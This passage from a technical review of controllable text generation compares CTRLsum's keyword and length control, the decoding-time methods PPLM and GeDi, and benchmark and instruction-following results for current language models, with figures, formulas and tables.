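| CTRLsum (keywords, pretrained BART) | 97.6% | 94.8% |

BART received no request, so its 29.0% is how often a name from the article appears in an ordinary summary. CTRLsum's 94.8% is 65.8 percentage points higher.

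The other rows show that the biggest improvement came with the transformer, the type of network in BART and in nearly all current language models. In the convolutional network that Fan and colleagues had used, keywords did worse than the older markers. A transformer trained from scratch on the news pairs, with no pretraining, mentioned 88.3% of the requested names. Pretraining added 6.5 points and raised ROUGE-1 from 43.69 to 45.65. CTRLsum therefore gets most of its control from the training pairs and the type of network, and needs pretraining mainly for better summaries.

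Because a summary can mention a name and still be wrong about it, He and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to check each summary against its article, for 100 names that mattered to the story and 100 that did not. By majority vote, the crowdworkers judged that the article supported 99% of the summaries for important names and 100% of those for unimportant names, compared with 98% of BART's ordinary summaries. These judgements may have been lenient. In one published sample, for the keyword "Transportation Security Administration", the summary says that the agency will give travellers more information about their status, but the article says only that they will receive a final written decision from it.

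The researchers also wanted ratings of the control itself, but the crowdworkers kept ignoring the request and judging the texts as general summaries. The researchers instead asked two people they knew, a physicist and a law graduate, to rate the summaries from 1 to 5. For accurate information about minor names, CTRLsum scored 4.0 and BART, which again received no request, scored 1.3. For important names, CTRLsum scored 3.5 and BART 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance. An ordinary summary already covers the main characters, so keywords are most useful to someone interested in a minor one.

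### Why a length code failed

He and colleagues compared CTRLsum's length control with the older kind of control code. They fine-tuned BART with the number of the length group in front of each article, then requested all five lengths for each of 1,000 documents. If every summary fell in the requested group, the correlation between requested and actual group would be 1. On news articles, the code's correlation was −0.02, so it had almost no effect on length. CTRLsum's was 0.53 on news and 0.48 on scientific papers.

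The researchers think that a strong summariser can already guess a suitable length from the article. A length code then hardly improves the model's predictions in training, so the model doesn't learn to use it. Keywords give the model much more information about the target summary, so they are harder to ignore.

Still, 0.53 indicates fairly loose control. When the researchers requested the length group of the reference summary, CTRLsum missed it by 0.87 groups on average, compared with 1.20 for BART, which received no length request.

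### What an opening adds

Openings and keywords were good at different things. In the test below, He and colleagues gave CTRLsum the same words as keywords, as an opening, or as both. For names, the keyword was the name alone, and the opening was "a summary focused on" followed by the name.

| Task | Keywords only | Opening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary mentions the requested name | 94.8% | 17.6% | 12.6% |
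| Contributions of a scientific paper (ROUGE-1) | 39.96 | 43.82 | 43.88 |
| Questions about news articles (F1) | 15.5 | 26.3 | 48.2 |

Several other openings for names, such as "What happened to [name]", also failed. The researchers report that the model is very sensitive to an opening's exact wording, so a user may have to try several and may find that none works.

The combination of keywords and an opening worked best for answering questions. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, CTRLsum achieved an F1 score of 48.2, although its training had contained no questions. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer. BART scored 32.6 when fine-tuned on the same summaries without keywords, and 8.2 without fine-tuning. With the opening alone, CTRLsum scored 26.3, less than the fine-tuned BART, so its advantage came from using the question's words as keywords. NewsQA includes some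 articles from CTRLsum's training data, but the advantage was about as large on SQuAD, a set of questions about other kinds of text, where CTRLsum scored 59.6 and BART 41.7. Models trained on questions and answers scored up to 73.0 on NewsQA and 94.6 on SQuAD.

In summarizing a paper's contributions, CTRLsum was hardly better than BART given the same opening, with a ROUGE-1 of 43.88 against 43.84 on 1,018 papers. In stating a patent's purpose in one sentence, it scored 33.64 against 29.05, because BART tended to continue into a full summary. But CTRLsum's ROUGE-2 on the patent task was slightly lower, at 11.37 against 11.80.

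### Summaries without a request

CTRLsum can also write ordinary summaries using the tagger's keywords. On CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles, it scored 45.65 on ROUGE-1 and BART scored 44.24. Its lead was similar on scientific papers, at 46.91 to 45.16. On patents, the two models were level on ROUGE-1, but CTRLsum scored lower on ROUGE-2, at 18.68 to BART's 19.53.

With keywords taken from the reference summaries, ROUGE-1 on news rose to 64.65. This is an upper limit, since a new article has no reference summary, but it shows that the tagger often picks different words from those the editors used.

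Human raters saw little difference between the summaries. Crowdworkers rated 100 summaries from each collection for factual consistency, relevance, fluency and coherence. Only one of the twelve comparisons between CTRLsum and BART was statistically significant, the one for relevance on scientific papers (4.3 against 4.1 out of 5). Even the 19 extra ROUGE points from the reference keywords left the ratings for news almost unchanged. He and colleagues warn that such raters are unreliable, and theirs had ignored instructions in the other test. Still, if 19 ROUGE points barely change the ratings, a gain of 1.4 is weak evidence of a better summary.

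### What the training needs

To build a model like CTRLsum, a developer needs:

- **A pretrained model that can read a document and write text.** He and colleagues used BART-large.
- **A pretrained model to fine-tune as the tagger.** They used BERT-large, which has about 340 million parameters. Users who always supply their own keywords could do without it.
- **A large number of documents with summaries.** CNN/DailyMail has 287,113 training pairs, with an average of 787 words per article and 55 per summary.

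The researchers trained a separate summariser and tagger for each kind of document. The summariser processed 64 examples per step and the tagger 128.

| Documents | Training steps for each model | Examples seen by the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 20,000 | 1.28 million |
| Scientific papers | 50,000 | 3.2 million |
| Patents | 300,000 | 19.2 million |

On the news data, this comes to about four and a half passes through the collection. If every example had filled the limits of 1,024 tokens for the document and 256 for the summary, the summariser would have needed about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations and the tagger about 5 × 10¹⁸, at six operations per parameter per token. Together, these rough upper limits come to less than a two-hundredth of the lower estimate for CTRL's pretraining, and about 11 GPU-hours at the speed of the LinMix run. The patent data took 15 times as many steps,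 which raises the limit to about a fifteenth of CTRL's lower estimate. The computation for fine-tuning is not always trivial, but none of these runs required pretraining a model for control.

A program extracts the keywords by comparing two existing texts, so they need no manual annotation, and nobody has to decide beforehand which attributes users will want. CTRLsum does need its own fine-tuning, but the same news model handles names, lengths and questions without separate training for any of them. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) write in *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models* that systems of this generation depend on training for each attribute, a common criticism that does not fit CTRLsum well.

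People had to write the summaries, however. At ten minutes each, 287,113 summaries would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. They were free for He and colleagues to use because CNN and the Daily Mail publish bullet-point highlights with their articles, just as scientists publish abstracts with their papers. A developer whose documents come without summaries, or whose language has few such websites, would have to pay people to write them.

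More recently, developers have begun to generate the summaries with language models. In *MMLDSum-LLM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarize 5,149 long illustrated documents, and accepted a summary only if three models all scored it above a threshold. This is much cheaper than hiring writers, but the summaries may be less accurate. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found 120 newly written human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source than the output of five models.

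The MMLDSum model also uses keywords in training, but users don't enter any. During fine-tuning, errors on keywords count several times as much as errors on other words. Later, during reinforcement learning, coverage of the source's keywords makes up half of the reward. Both steps are meant to stop the model from leaving out important facts, which the researchers had found to be its most common failure.

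### Dropping parts of the recipe

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did without CTRLsum's tagger in *Latent Prompt Tuning for Text Summarization*. They fine-tuned BART-large on each article in two forms, one with the keywords in front and one with only the word "summarize". An extra term in the loss penalised differences between the two sets of predictions, which pulled those made without keywords towards those made with them. With keywords from the reference summaries, the model scored 57.32 ROUGE-1 on news, compared with 44.62 for plain BART. Without keywords it scored 45.22, a gain of 0.6 points over plain BART and less than half of what He and colleagues gained with their tagger.

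Length codes did better in the same experiments. When the input stated the reference summary's length to within five tokens, ROUGE-1 rose to 45.71. He and colleagues' code had lowered ROUGE-1 slightly, perhaps because its five groups were too coarse to help much.

*PromptSum* (Ravaut, Chen and colleagues, 2023) freezes the summariser PEGASUS and fine-tunes only 204,800 parameters, which the model takes as input alongside the document. Users enter names as ordinary words. But PromptSum relies on an extra pretraining stage, which CTRLsum does not need. This stage updates the whole model for 400,000 steps of 256 documents each, 80 times as many examples as were used to train CTRLsum's summariser on news. The extra stage helped a great deal when training pairs were scarce, but brought no benefit when all of the news pairs were available (ROUGE-1 was 40.06 with it and 40.25 without).

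Xu, Karim and colleagues (2024), in *Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization*, kept the tagger but replaced the fine-tuned summariser with an unmodified chat model. They trained the tagger on only 1,000 examples and put the phrases it chose into the chat model's prompt. Adding the phrases raised ROUGE-1 by an average of 4.1 points across four collections for Anthropic's Claude Instant and 2.2 for Mistral-7B, a small open model. People who checked Claude Instant's summaries of news articles against a list of important facts found 52.4% of the facts when the prompt included the phrases and 43.8% when it didn't.

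The phrases also caused errors, because a keyword makes a model more likely to write about something whether or not the document supports it. Mistral's score on an automatic measure of faithfulness fell on all four collections. If an article denied something, Mistral sometimes picked up the phrase and ignored the denial. Phrases from outside the article were riskier. When Xu and colleagues added phrases that occurred in the reference summary but not in the source, Claude Instant's ROUGE scores rose but its faithfulness score fell, from 60.0 to 45.9 on scientific papers.

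### Keywords inside an instruction

By 2022, users could ask a model to focus on a word. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared CTRLsum with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They took 100 CNN articles, chose two names from each and asked three people which summary was better for a reader interested in that name. A majority preferred GPT-3 in nearly 70% of the 200 comparisons. The raters said GPT-3's summaries were more coherent and gave more context, while CTRLsum's often read like a list of separate facts.

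CTRLsum also follows its keywords very literally. When asked who the defendant was in an article about an investigation of Donald Trump, it wrote about his Republican "defenders", apparently because the words are similar. GPT-3 did list defendants, but wrongly included the FBI and the Department of Justice.

A higher ROUGE score doesn't always mean that people prefer the summaries. In a test of ordinary summaries of CNN articles, people chose GPT-3's as the best for 58% of articles and those of BRIO, a fine-tuned summariser, for 36%. Yet GPT-3's ROUGE-1 score was 31.86 and BRIO's was 38.49. A fine-tuned model learns to imitate the style of the reference summaries, which raises its ROUGE score. CTRLsum's lead over BART comes from a fairer comparison, since both had learned from the same summaries, but its ROUGE scores are weak evidence of how it compares with a chatbot.

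Small models respond less well to instructions than larger ones. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model, more than twice CTRLsum's size, to focus on a given topic. Its score for that topic rose only from 0.14 to 0.16. Activation steering raised it to 0.25, but strong steering caused repetition and invented facts. In larger models, instructions worked about as well as steering, and combining the two worked best.

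Instructed models took longer to control length reliably. Ryu and colleagues asked for summaries of a given length, set as a percentage of the article's length, and let the model revise up to 20 times. Even then, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, missed the target by more than five percentage points in 69.84% of cases. It failed on topics in only 0.38% of cases, but that test was easier, since a summary passed if it was at least as close to the topic as the least focused reference summary. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), the same model included the requested keywords in 98% of cases but wrote the requested number of sentences in only 73%.

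One reason is that models misjudge how much they have written. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), three small models estimated the length of their own output less accurately as the text grew longer. Ryu and colleagues found that better instructions could largely solve the problem. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 how to measure its draft step by step and had it explain its mistake before trying again. Its failure rate for length fell from 49.36% to 0.55%, though each summary needed about two revisions.

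Long lists of keywords were once difficult too. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. When the software company Arize repeated the test in May 2026, the new models included all 500 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*). GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words. But a model can invent the content of such a report, whereas a summary has to fit the words to what the document says.

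Current models can therefore do most of what CTRLsum did, without a tagger or any fine-tuning by the user. Fine-tuning can still produce better summaries. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), three commercial models followed requests for more complete or more concise summaries, but open models fine-tuned for the task scored higher on quality.

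## PPLM, GeDi and plain prompting: control without a new pretraining run

CTRLsum avoided a new pretraining run but still required fine-tuning the model that writes the text. Decoding-time methods leave that model unchanged and adjust its next-token probabilities as it writes. Three months after CTRL came out, *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) described PPLM, a decoding-time method that needs almost no training but is very slow. Salesforce's GeDi, which is much faster, followed in 2020. Most people now just write an instruction, which works because the model's developer has already paid to train the model to follow instructions.

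### How PPLM steers a finished model

PPLM is based on Bayes' rule. For a text $x$ and an attribute $a$,

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x).$$

An ordinary language model supplies $p(x)$. A very small attribute model can estimate the other factor, $p(a \mid x)$, which is the probability that a given text has the attribute. Dathathri and colleagues wrote lists of words for topics, which need no training. For sentiment, they trained a single-layer classifier, with about 1,000 parameters per attribute, on sentences from film reviews. Their language model was the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

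Nobody can score every possible text, so PPLM adjusts the model a little before each token. A transformer keeps a set of numbers for every token it has processed and uses them to predict later tokens. PPLM changes these stored numbers and leaves the parameters alone. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It runs the language model to get the probabilities of the next token.
2. It calculates how probable the attribute is. With a word list, this is the total probability of the listed words.
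3. It calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the stored numbers to make the attribute more probable.
4. It moves the stored numbers a short way in that direction. It carries out steps 1 to 4 between three and ten times.
5. It runs the model on the changed numbers and draws the next token.

If $H$ stands for the stored numbers and $\Delta H$ for the total change so far, each repetition makes the update

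$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\gamma$ controls how far the length of the gradient affects it.

With nothing to hold it back, this procedure soon produces nonsense that happens to satisfy the attribute model. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows as the changed predictions move away from the original ones. They also mix the two sets of predictions before drawing a token:

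$$p_{\text{final}} \propto p_{\text{changed}}^{\,g} \times p_{\text{original}}^{\,1-g},$$

with $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the steering raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1. With $g = 0.9$, the mixture brings it back down to about 0.05, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Changing the stored numbers also affects words that are not on the list. Given the opening "The issue focused" and a list of science words, the model wrote about a question that had puzzled philosophers, and then used "laws", its first word from the list. Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM directly with a simpler method that multiplies the probability of every listed word by 11, and found that 47.8% of PPLM's texts were on topic, against 35.7% of the simpler method's.

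PPLM can satisfy its attribute model in unintended ways. When Dathathri and colleagues asked for a negative continuation of "The chicken", PPLM turned the last word into "chickenpox" and generated a warning about a bad flu season.

### PPLM's comparison with CTRL

Dathathri and colleagues tried seven topics and had people judge whether each text was on topic. They also tested a second form of control, which generates several texts and keeps the one the attribute model rates highest.

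| | On the requested topic | With the requested sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one text | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| PPLM, one text | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| PPLM, best of several | 51.7% | 73.7% |

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from steering. Unsteered GPT-2 rarely writes about religion or the army, so there was seldom a good text to pick. For sentiment, picking the best text helped as much as steering, and the two together worked much better than either alone.

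CTRL had a suitable code for only five of the topics. Dathathri and colleagues used "Legal", "Politics", "Science", "Technologies" for computers and "Christianity" for religion. They found no code for the military or for space, so they dropped both from the comparison. PPLM needs only a new list of words to cover a new topic.

On the five shared topics, PPLM scored 56% and CTRL 50%. This is weak evidence that PPLM is better. CTRL's score is based on only 100 texts, so chance could easily produce a six-point gap. PPLM also generated several texts per opening and kept the best, while CTRL generated only one. CTRL's scores ranged from 25% for law to 100% for religion. On sentiment, CTRL's rating codes did slightly better than PPLM (76.7% to 70.0%), but on only 30 texts. Human ratings of fluency on topics were almost the same, at 3.63 out of 5 for CTRL and 3.61 for PPLM.

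PPLM therefore roughly matched a model nearly five times the size of the one it was steering, at least where CTRL had a code.

### GeDi: a small model with codes guides a large one

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) returned to control codes. The team included three of CTRL's developers, Keskar, McCann and Socher. They fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on labelled text with a code in front of each example, then used this small model to guide the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL.

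At each step the guide makes two sets of predictions, one with the wanted code $c$ and one with the opposite code $\bar{c}$. Bayes' rule turns them into the probability that the text will have the wanted attribute if it continues with token $x_t$:

$$P(c \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P(c)\, p_{\text{guide}}(x_{\le t} \mid c)}{P(c)\, p_{\text{guide}}(x_{\le t} \mid c) + P(\bar{c})\, p_{\text{guide}}(x_{\le t} \mid \bar{c})}.$$

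CTRL ranks possible sources for a finished text in much the same way. GeDi does the calculation for every candidate token and multiplies the large model's probabilities by the result:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto p_{\text{large}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \times P(c \mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}.$$

The exponent $\omega$ sets the strength of the control.

In an invented example, the opening is "The soup was" and the request is for positive text. Suppose the large model gives nonzero probability to only two next tokens, the guide assigns the opening the same probability under both codes, the codes have equal priors, and $\omega$ is 2.

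| Next token | Large model | Guide, positive code | Guide, negative code | $P(c \mid x_{\le t})$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.40 × 0.8² = 0.256 | 0.91 |
| cold | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.60 × 0.2² = 0.024 | 0.09 |

The guide gives "delicious" a probability of less than 1%, perhaps because it was trained on film reviews, which rarely mention soup. This low probability doesn't matter because GeDi uses only the ratio between the guide's predictions under the two codes. A word such as "cinematic" is likely under both codes, so its ratio is close to one and GeDi does not favour it.

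The working version also averages the guide's log-probabilities over the length of the text, which Krause and colleagues found more reliable for texts of different lengths, and removes tokens that the guide gives a low probability of having the attribute.

An ordinary classifier would process the text once with each candidate token attached, or 20,000 times for a vocabulary of 20,000. GeDi's guide is a language model, so it scores all the candidates in each run and needs only two runs per step. The guide must use the same tokens as the large model, but it needs only that model's next-token probabilities, whereas PPLM needs access to the model's internal states.

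### Positive and negative books

Krause and colleagues tested whether an attribute learned from one kind of text carries over to another. They trained the guide on film reviews, gave the systems 50 openings from book chapters, and had people rate the continuations from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). The raters also noted whether a text resembled a film review or an Amazon review.

| System | Rating, positive requested | Rating, negative requested | Resembled film reviews | Resembled Amazon reviews |
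|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi | 3.65 | 1.98 | 2% and 7% | 1% and 8% |
| The guide writing alone | 3.36 | 2.15 | 61% and 65% | 11% and 8% |
| GPT-2 XL with PPLM | 3.53 | 2.62 | 3% and 2% | 3% and 5% |
| CTRL | 2.86 | 2.90 | 10% and 4% | 29% and 32% |

(The two percentages are for positive and negative requests.)

CTRL's rating codes had no visible effect on the tone of a book. The model had learned them from product reviews, and nearly a third of its texts drifted into that style. GeDi's guide model had the same problem when it generated text on its own, producing film reviews most of the time. When Krause and colleagues used it only to compare two codes, the film reviews almost disappeared and sentiment control became stronger.

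GeDi can also steer text away from an unwanted attribute. A guide trained on toxic and non-toxic comments lowered the average toxicity of GPT-2 XL's texts from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, with no loss of quality. CTRL's codes are poorly suited to this because they name sources to imitate.

For topics, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on AG News, which contains news articles in four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology). They put a topic name in front of each article, with a "true" code if the topic matched and a "false" code if it didn't. After training, the guide could also steer GPT-2 XL towards new topics, such as space, history, education, cars and climate, although this worked less well when the opening was long. They tried only single-token topics. CTRL was trained on far more topics but worked poorly with codes that weren't in its training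 data.

Training a guide took less than a day on one graphics processor. The guide needs labelled examples, as any control code does. When Krause and colleagues also trained it directly as a classifier, the share of texts on the requested news topic rose from 61% to 74%, as judged by a separate classifier.

### Saved training against slower writing

Krause and colleagues timed GPT-2 XL alone and with each method.

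| | Seconds per token | Time for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.060 | 15 seconds |
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi | 0.095 | 24 seconds |
| GPT-2 XL with PPLM, ten updates | 3.116 | 13 minutes |

GeDi's overhead is about what the model sizes suggest. Running its 345-million-parameter guide model twice adds 46% to the arithmetic of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, and the measured time rose by 58%. PPLM runs the large model forwards and backwards ten times for each token, so it took 52 times as long as GPT-2 XL alone.

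Some methods reweight tokens with less computation. Zandie and Mahoor trained a topic model, a simple statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, and added each word's score for the chosen topic to the language model's own score. Adding the scores takes almost no computation. Theirs was the fastest controlled method they timed, and PPLM was the slowest. But the topic scores ignore context, so "bank" counts towards finance even in a text about a river.

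Schiller and colleagues needed about 120 GPU-hours to teach CTRL new codes by fine-tuning. At the speeds above, PPLM's extra computation reaches that total after about 550 texts of 256 tokens. GeDi's reaches it after about 39,000 texts, including a day of training. If an hour on one of CTRL's processor cores counts as a GPU-hour, PPLM's overhead would match CTRL's whole pretraining after about 400,000 texts, and GeDi's after about 35 million. The chips differ, so these figures could be off by a factor of several. PPLM makes sense for trying out an idea on a few dozen texts, but for anything larger, fine-tuning or a guide soon takes less compute.

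### Twelve systems on the same openings

These methods were mostly tested on different openings and with different classifiers, so their published scores are hard to compare. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) re-ran 12 systems on the same 7,231 openings, three times each. It measured control effectiveness with three classifiers and averaged the results, because a single classifier can mislead. One classifier found the requested sentiment in 97.6% of GeDi's texts, and another in only 81.0%.

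They measured fluency with SLOR, which for a text $S$ of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)\right).$$

Here $p_M$ is the probability that a separate language model assigns to the text, and $p_u$ is the product of its tokens' general frequencies. Subtracting the second term keeps a text from losing points for using rare words. The diversity score is the share of three-word sequences in a system's output that are distinct.

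| System | Where control enters | Topic control | Fluency (SLOR) | Different three-word sequences | Seconds per text | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | pretraining | 40.6% | 15.0 | 8.5% | 1.93 | 14.4 GB |
| Prior CTG | fine-tuning | 84.3% | 11.1 | 76.5% | 0.31 | 6.6 GB |
| PPLM | decoding | 72.1% | 13.1 | 66.9% | 11.71 | 1.5 GB |
| GeDi | decoding, with a fine-tuned guide | 84.0% | 11.5 | 89.1% | 3.15 | 9.4 GB |
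| Falcon 40B | prompt | 45.9% | 12.8 | 64.3% | 1.35 | 83.6 GB |
| Llama 2 70B | prompt | 55.6% | 13.4 | 59.4% | 1.92 | 137.9 GB |

Prior CTG learns a representation of each attribute and feeds it to GPT-2 in front of the text. It has the best topic control, and it takes the least time because all of its training happens beforehand. The prompted models were scored on prompts without examples. Adding two examples lowered their scores, so the prompts may have been poor.

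The times are for texts with different maximum lengths. Lorandi and Belz capped output at 256 tokens for CTRL, 100 for GeDi and the prompted models, and 50 for PPLM and Prior CTG. If every text reached its limit, CTRL took about 0.008 seconds per token, GeDi 0.03 and PPLM 0.23. PPLM also steered a smaller model than GeDi did, and the prompted models ran on faster chips.

### Why CTRL's 40.6% is too low

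Lorandi and Belz requested the four AG News topics, but CTRL has no codes with the same meanings. They used its "Fitness" code for "Sports", its "Finance" and "Legal" codes for "Business", and three codes on computing, science and technology for "Science/Technology". They found no code for "World". The classifiers had learned the four topics from news articles. Even if CTRL followed its codes perfectly, it would write gym advice for "Sports" instead of a match report, and a question about a landlord for "Business" instead of company news.

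The missing "World" code probably did not lower the score. PPLM had no word lists for three of the four topics and still scored 72.1%, which would be impossible if missing topics counted as failures. These gaps do mean that the averages cover different topics, and PPLM's comes entirely from "Science/Technology", the easiest topic for every system.

GeDi, by contrast, had an advantage because its guide learned its topics from AG News, the same collection used to train the classifiers. One of the three classifiers also came from Prior CTG's developers. The prompted models had to infer what the labels meant. The ranking therefore reflects how closely each system's version of a topic matches AG News, as well as how reliably the system follows a request. A fair test of CTRL would request the kinds of text its codes name, but this comparison did not include one.

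CTRL was by far the most fluent system and the least diverse, possibly for the same reason. Lorandi and Belz attribute the low diversity to CTRL's strong reliance on its codes. But the settings they list for CTRL omit the repetition penalty that its developers recommended, while those for GeDi include it. Without the penalty, CTRL may have repeated phrases, which would lower its diversity score and raise SLOR, the fluency score, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. In the comparison by Dathathri and colleagues, CTRL's texts were about as varied as PPLM's, with 93% and 94% of three-word sequences being distinct, but these were counted over far fewer texts.

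### Keywords and combined requests

Lorandi and Belz tested keyword control by asking for texts containing a set of words such as "torpedo", "headquarters", "infantry" and "battlefield". C BART, a fine-tuned version of BART, included all of the words every time. Llama 2 70B, prompted without examples, included at least one of the words in 89.8% of texts but all of them in only 27.6%.

C BART starts from the keywords and repeatedly inserts or replaces tokens around them, so the keywords are there from the beginning. A model that writes from left to right has to fit them in as it goes. C BART was also fast, taking 0.05 seconds per text. However, its texts were limited to 20 tokens and were much less fluent than Llama 2's, with a SLOR of 9.7 against 13.2.

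BOLT, a decoding-time method that searches for small adjustments to the model's scores, took almost five minutes per text and included all the keywords in 26.7% of cases.

Control also weakened when the request specified both a sentiment and a topic. Prior CTG got the sentiment right in 85.5% of texts and the topic right in 64.9%, but got both right in only 53.9%. Researchers usually report the average of the two separate scores, which here would be 75.2%.

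### Published scores and re-run scores

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their results with the originally published ones. Five were lower and three higher.

| System and attribute | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
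| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.31, and Lorandi and Belz conclude that published scores may substantially misrepresent what systems can do.

The DExperts row probably reflects a run with steering switched off. DExperts takes the difference between the scores of a model fine-tuned on positive text and one fine-tuned on negative text, multiplies it by a strength called alpha, and adds the result to the main model's scores. The settings that Lorandi and Belz list for DExperts include an alpha of 0.0, which makes the added term zero. An unsteered model asked equally often for positive and negative text would get half of the requests right by chance, and DExperts got 50.5%. Without this row, the correlation rises to about 0.74, but BOLT and CAT-PAW still have gaps of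 more than ten points, so the warning still applies, though less strongly.

Another system, Multi CTG, satisfied both parts of a combined request in 12.5% of texts, the rate expected by chance with eight possible combinations. It may not have been working properly either.

### Prompting current models

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently beat general-purpose models, but the two general-purpose models they prompted date from 2023. Newer models have largely solved the keyword task. In 2026, Arize found that new models could fit 500 given words into a report. It also re-ran three models from the original 2025 test and confirmed their old limits, so the improvement came from the models and not from a change in the test.

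Leaving words out is slightly different from putting them in, because a single forbidden word anywhere in the text is a failure. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided forbidden words in 99.9% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 99.6%. The open models avoided them in 75% to 91%. Size did not explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did slightly worse than an eight-billion-parameter Llama.

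How reliably a model follows a format instruction depends on what it has to count. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o always added a title and avoided commas when asked. It used the right number of bullet points in 88% of cases and the right number of paragraphs in 87%, but met a specific character count in only 62%. A model can check for a comma at each token, but to count, it has to keep a running total.

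Length is still harder to control in long texts. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested 26 models on requests for texts of up to 32,000 words. Most followed requests for short texts reasonably well but did much worse beyond a certain length. Almost none could write as much as its developer advertised. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did best, ahead of models built specifically for long texts.

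Models have the most trouble when they must meet many different requirements at once. A model that follows each of ten independent instructions 95% of the time follows all ten only 60% of the time. With 80 instructions, it follows them all less than 2% of the time. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews tests that show this pattern. In one from 2026, five models received up to 160 rules, and by 80 rules almost every answer broke at least one. In another, GPT-5 satisfied every item on lists of up to 20 criteria in 77.9% of dialogues.

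Instructions written for real products are especially demanding. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions for AI agents, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Kutomanov reports that even the best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely. Models also follow instructions less accurately as a conversation gets longer. In a 2026 test with 50-turn conversations, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns when there was one constraint, and by more than 38% when there were several.

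Some of these failures come from conflicting instructions. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that longer lists of instructions contain more conflicts, which no text can satisfy in full. When they had the software revise each answer after generation, the share of instructions it followed rose by up to seven percentage points with two instructions and up to four with ten, but every text required extra computation. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt takes less computation. In one test that Kutomanov describes, this often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%.

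A plain request to a good current model is now the obvious first step for controlling topic or tone, or for working with a list of words. If a rule must hold every time, a program can check each text and request another when it fails. Most of these tests already use programs to check the answers for scoring. Most of the models tested are from 2025, so the figures probably understate what the newest models can do.

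### The training behind an instruction

A model that has only been pretrained often continues an instruction instead of following it, so developers teach it to follow instructions in a separate stage. Kutomanov describes two early examples. Google fine-tuned FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, on more than 60 tasks written as instructions. It then beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds left out of the fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, then used reinforcement learning to make its answers score well with human raters. People preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

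The developer runs this stage once, and every user benefits. For the instruction-following Olmo 3, it took 7,128 GPU-hours, or less than 0.03 GPU-seconds per text when spread over a billion texts. By comparison, GeDi adds about nine seconds to the generation of a 256-token text, and PPLM adds 13 minutes.

Prompting a large model still takes a lot of computation. At two operations per parameter, Llama 2 70B needs 140 billion operations for each token, while GPT-2 XL and its GeDi guide together need about 4.4 billion. The model also has to process the prompt. A prompt as long as those in AGENTIF contains well over 2,000 tokens, several times as many as a short answer, while a control code is usually a single token. For a service that writes millions of short texts with the same few attributes, a small fine-tuned model can therefore be much cheaper to run than a large prompted one.

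## MeCo and Step 3.5 Flash: labels that make pretraining cheaper

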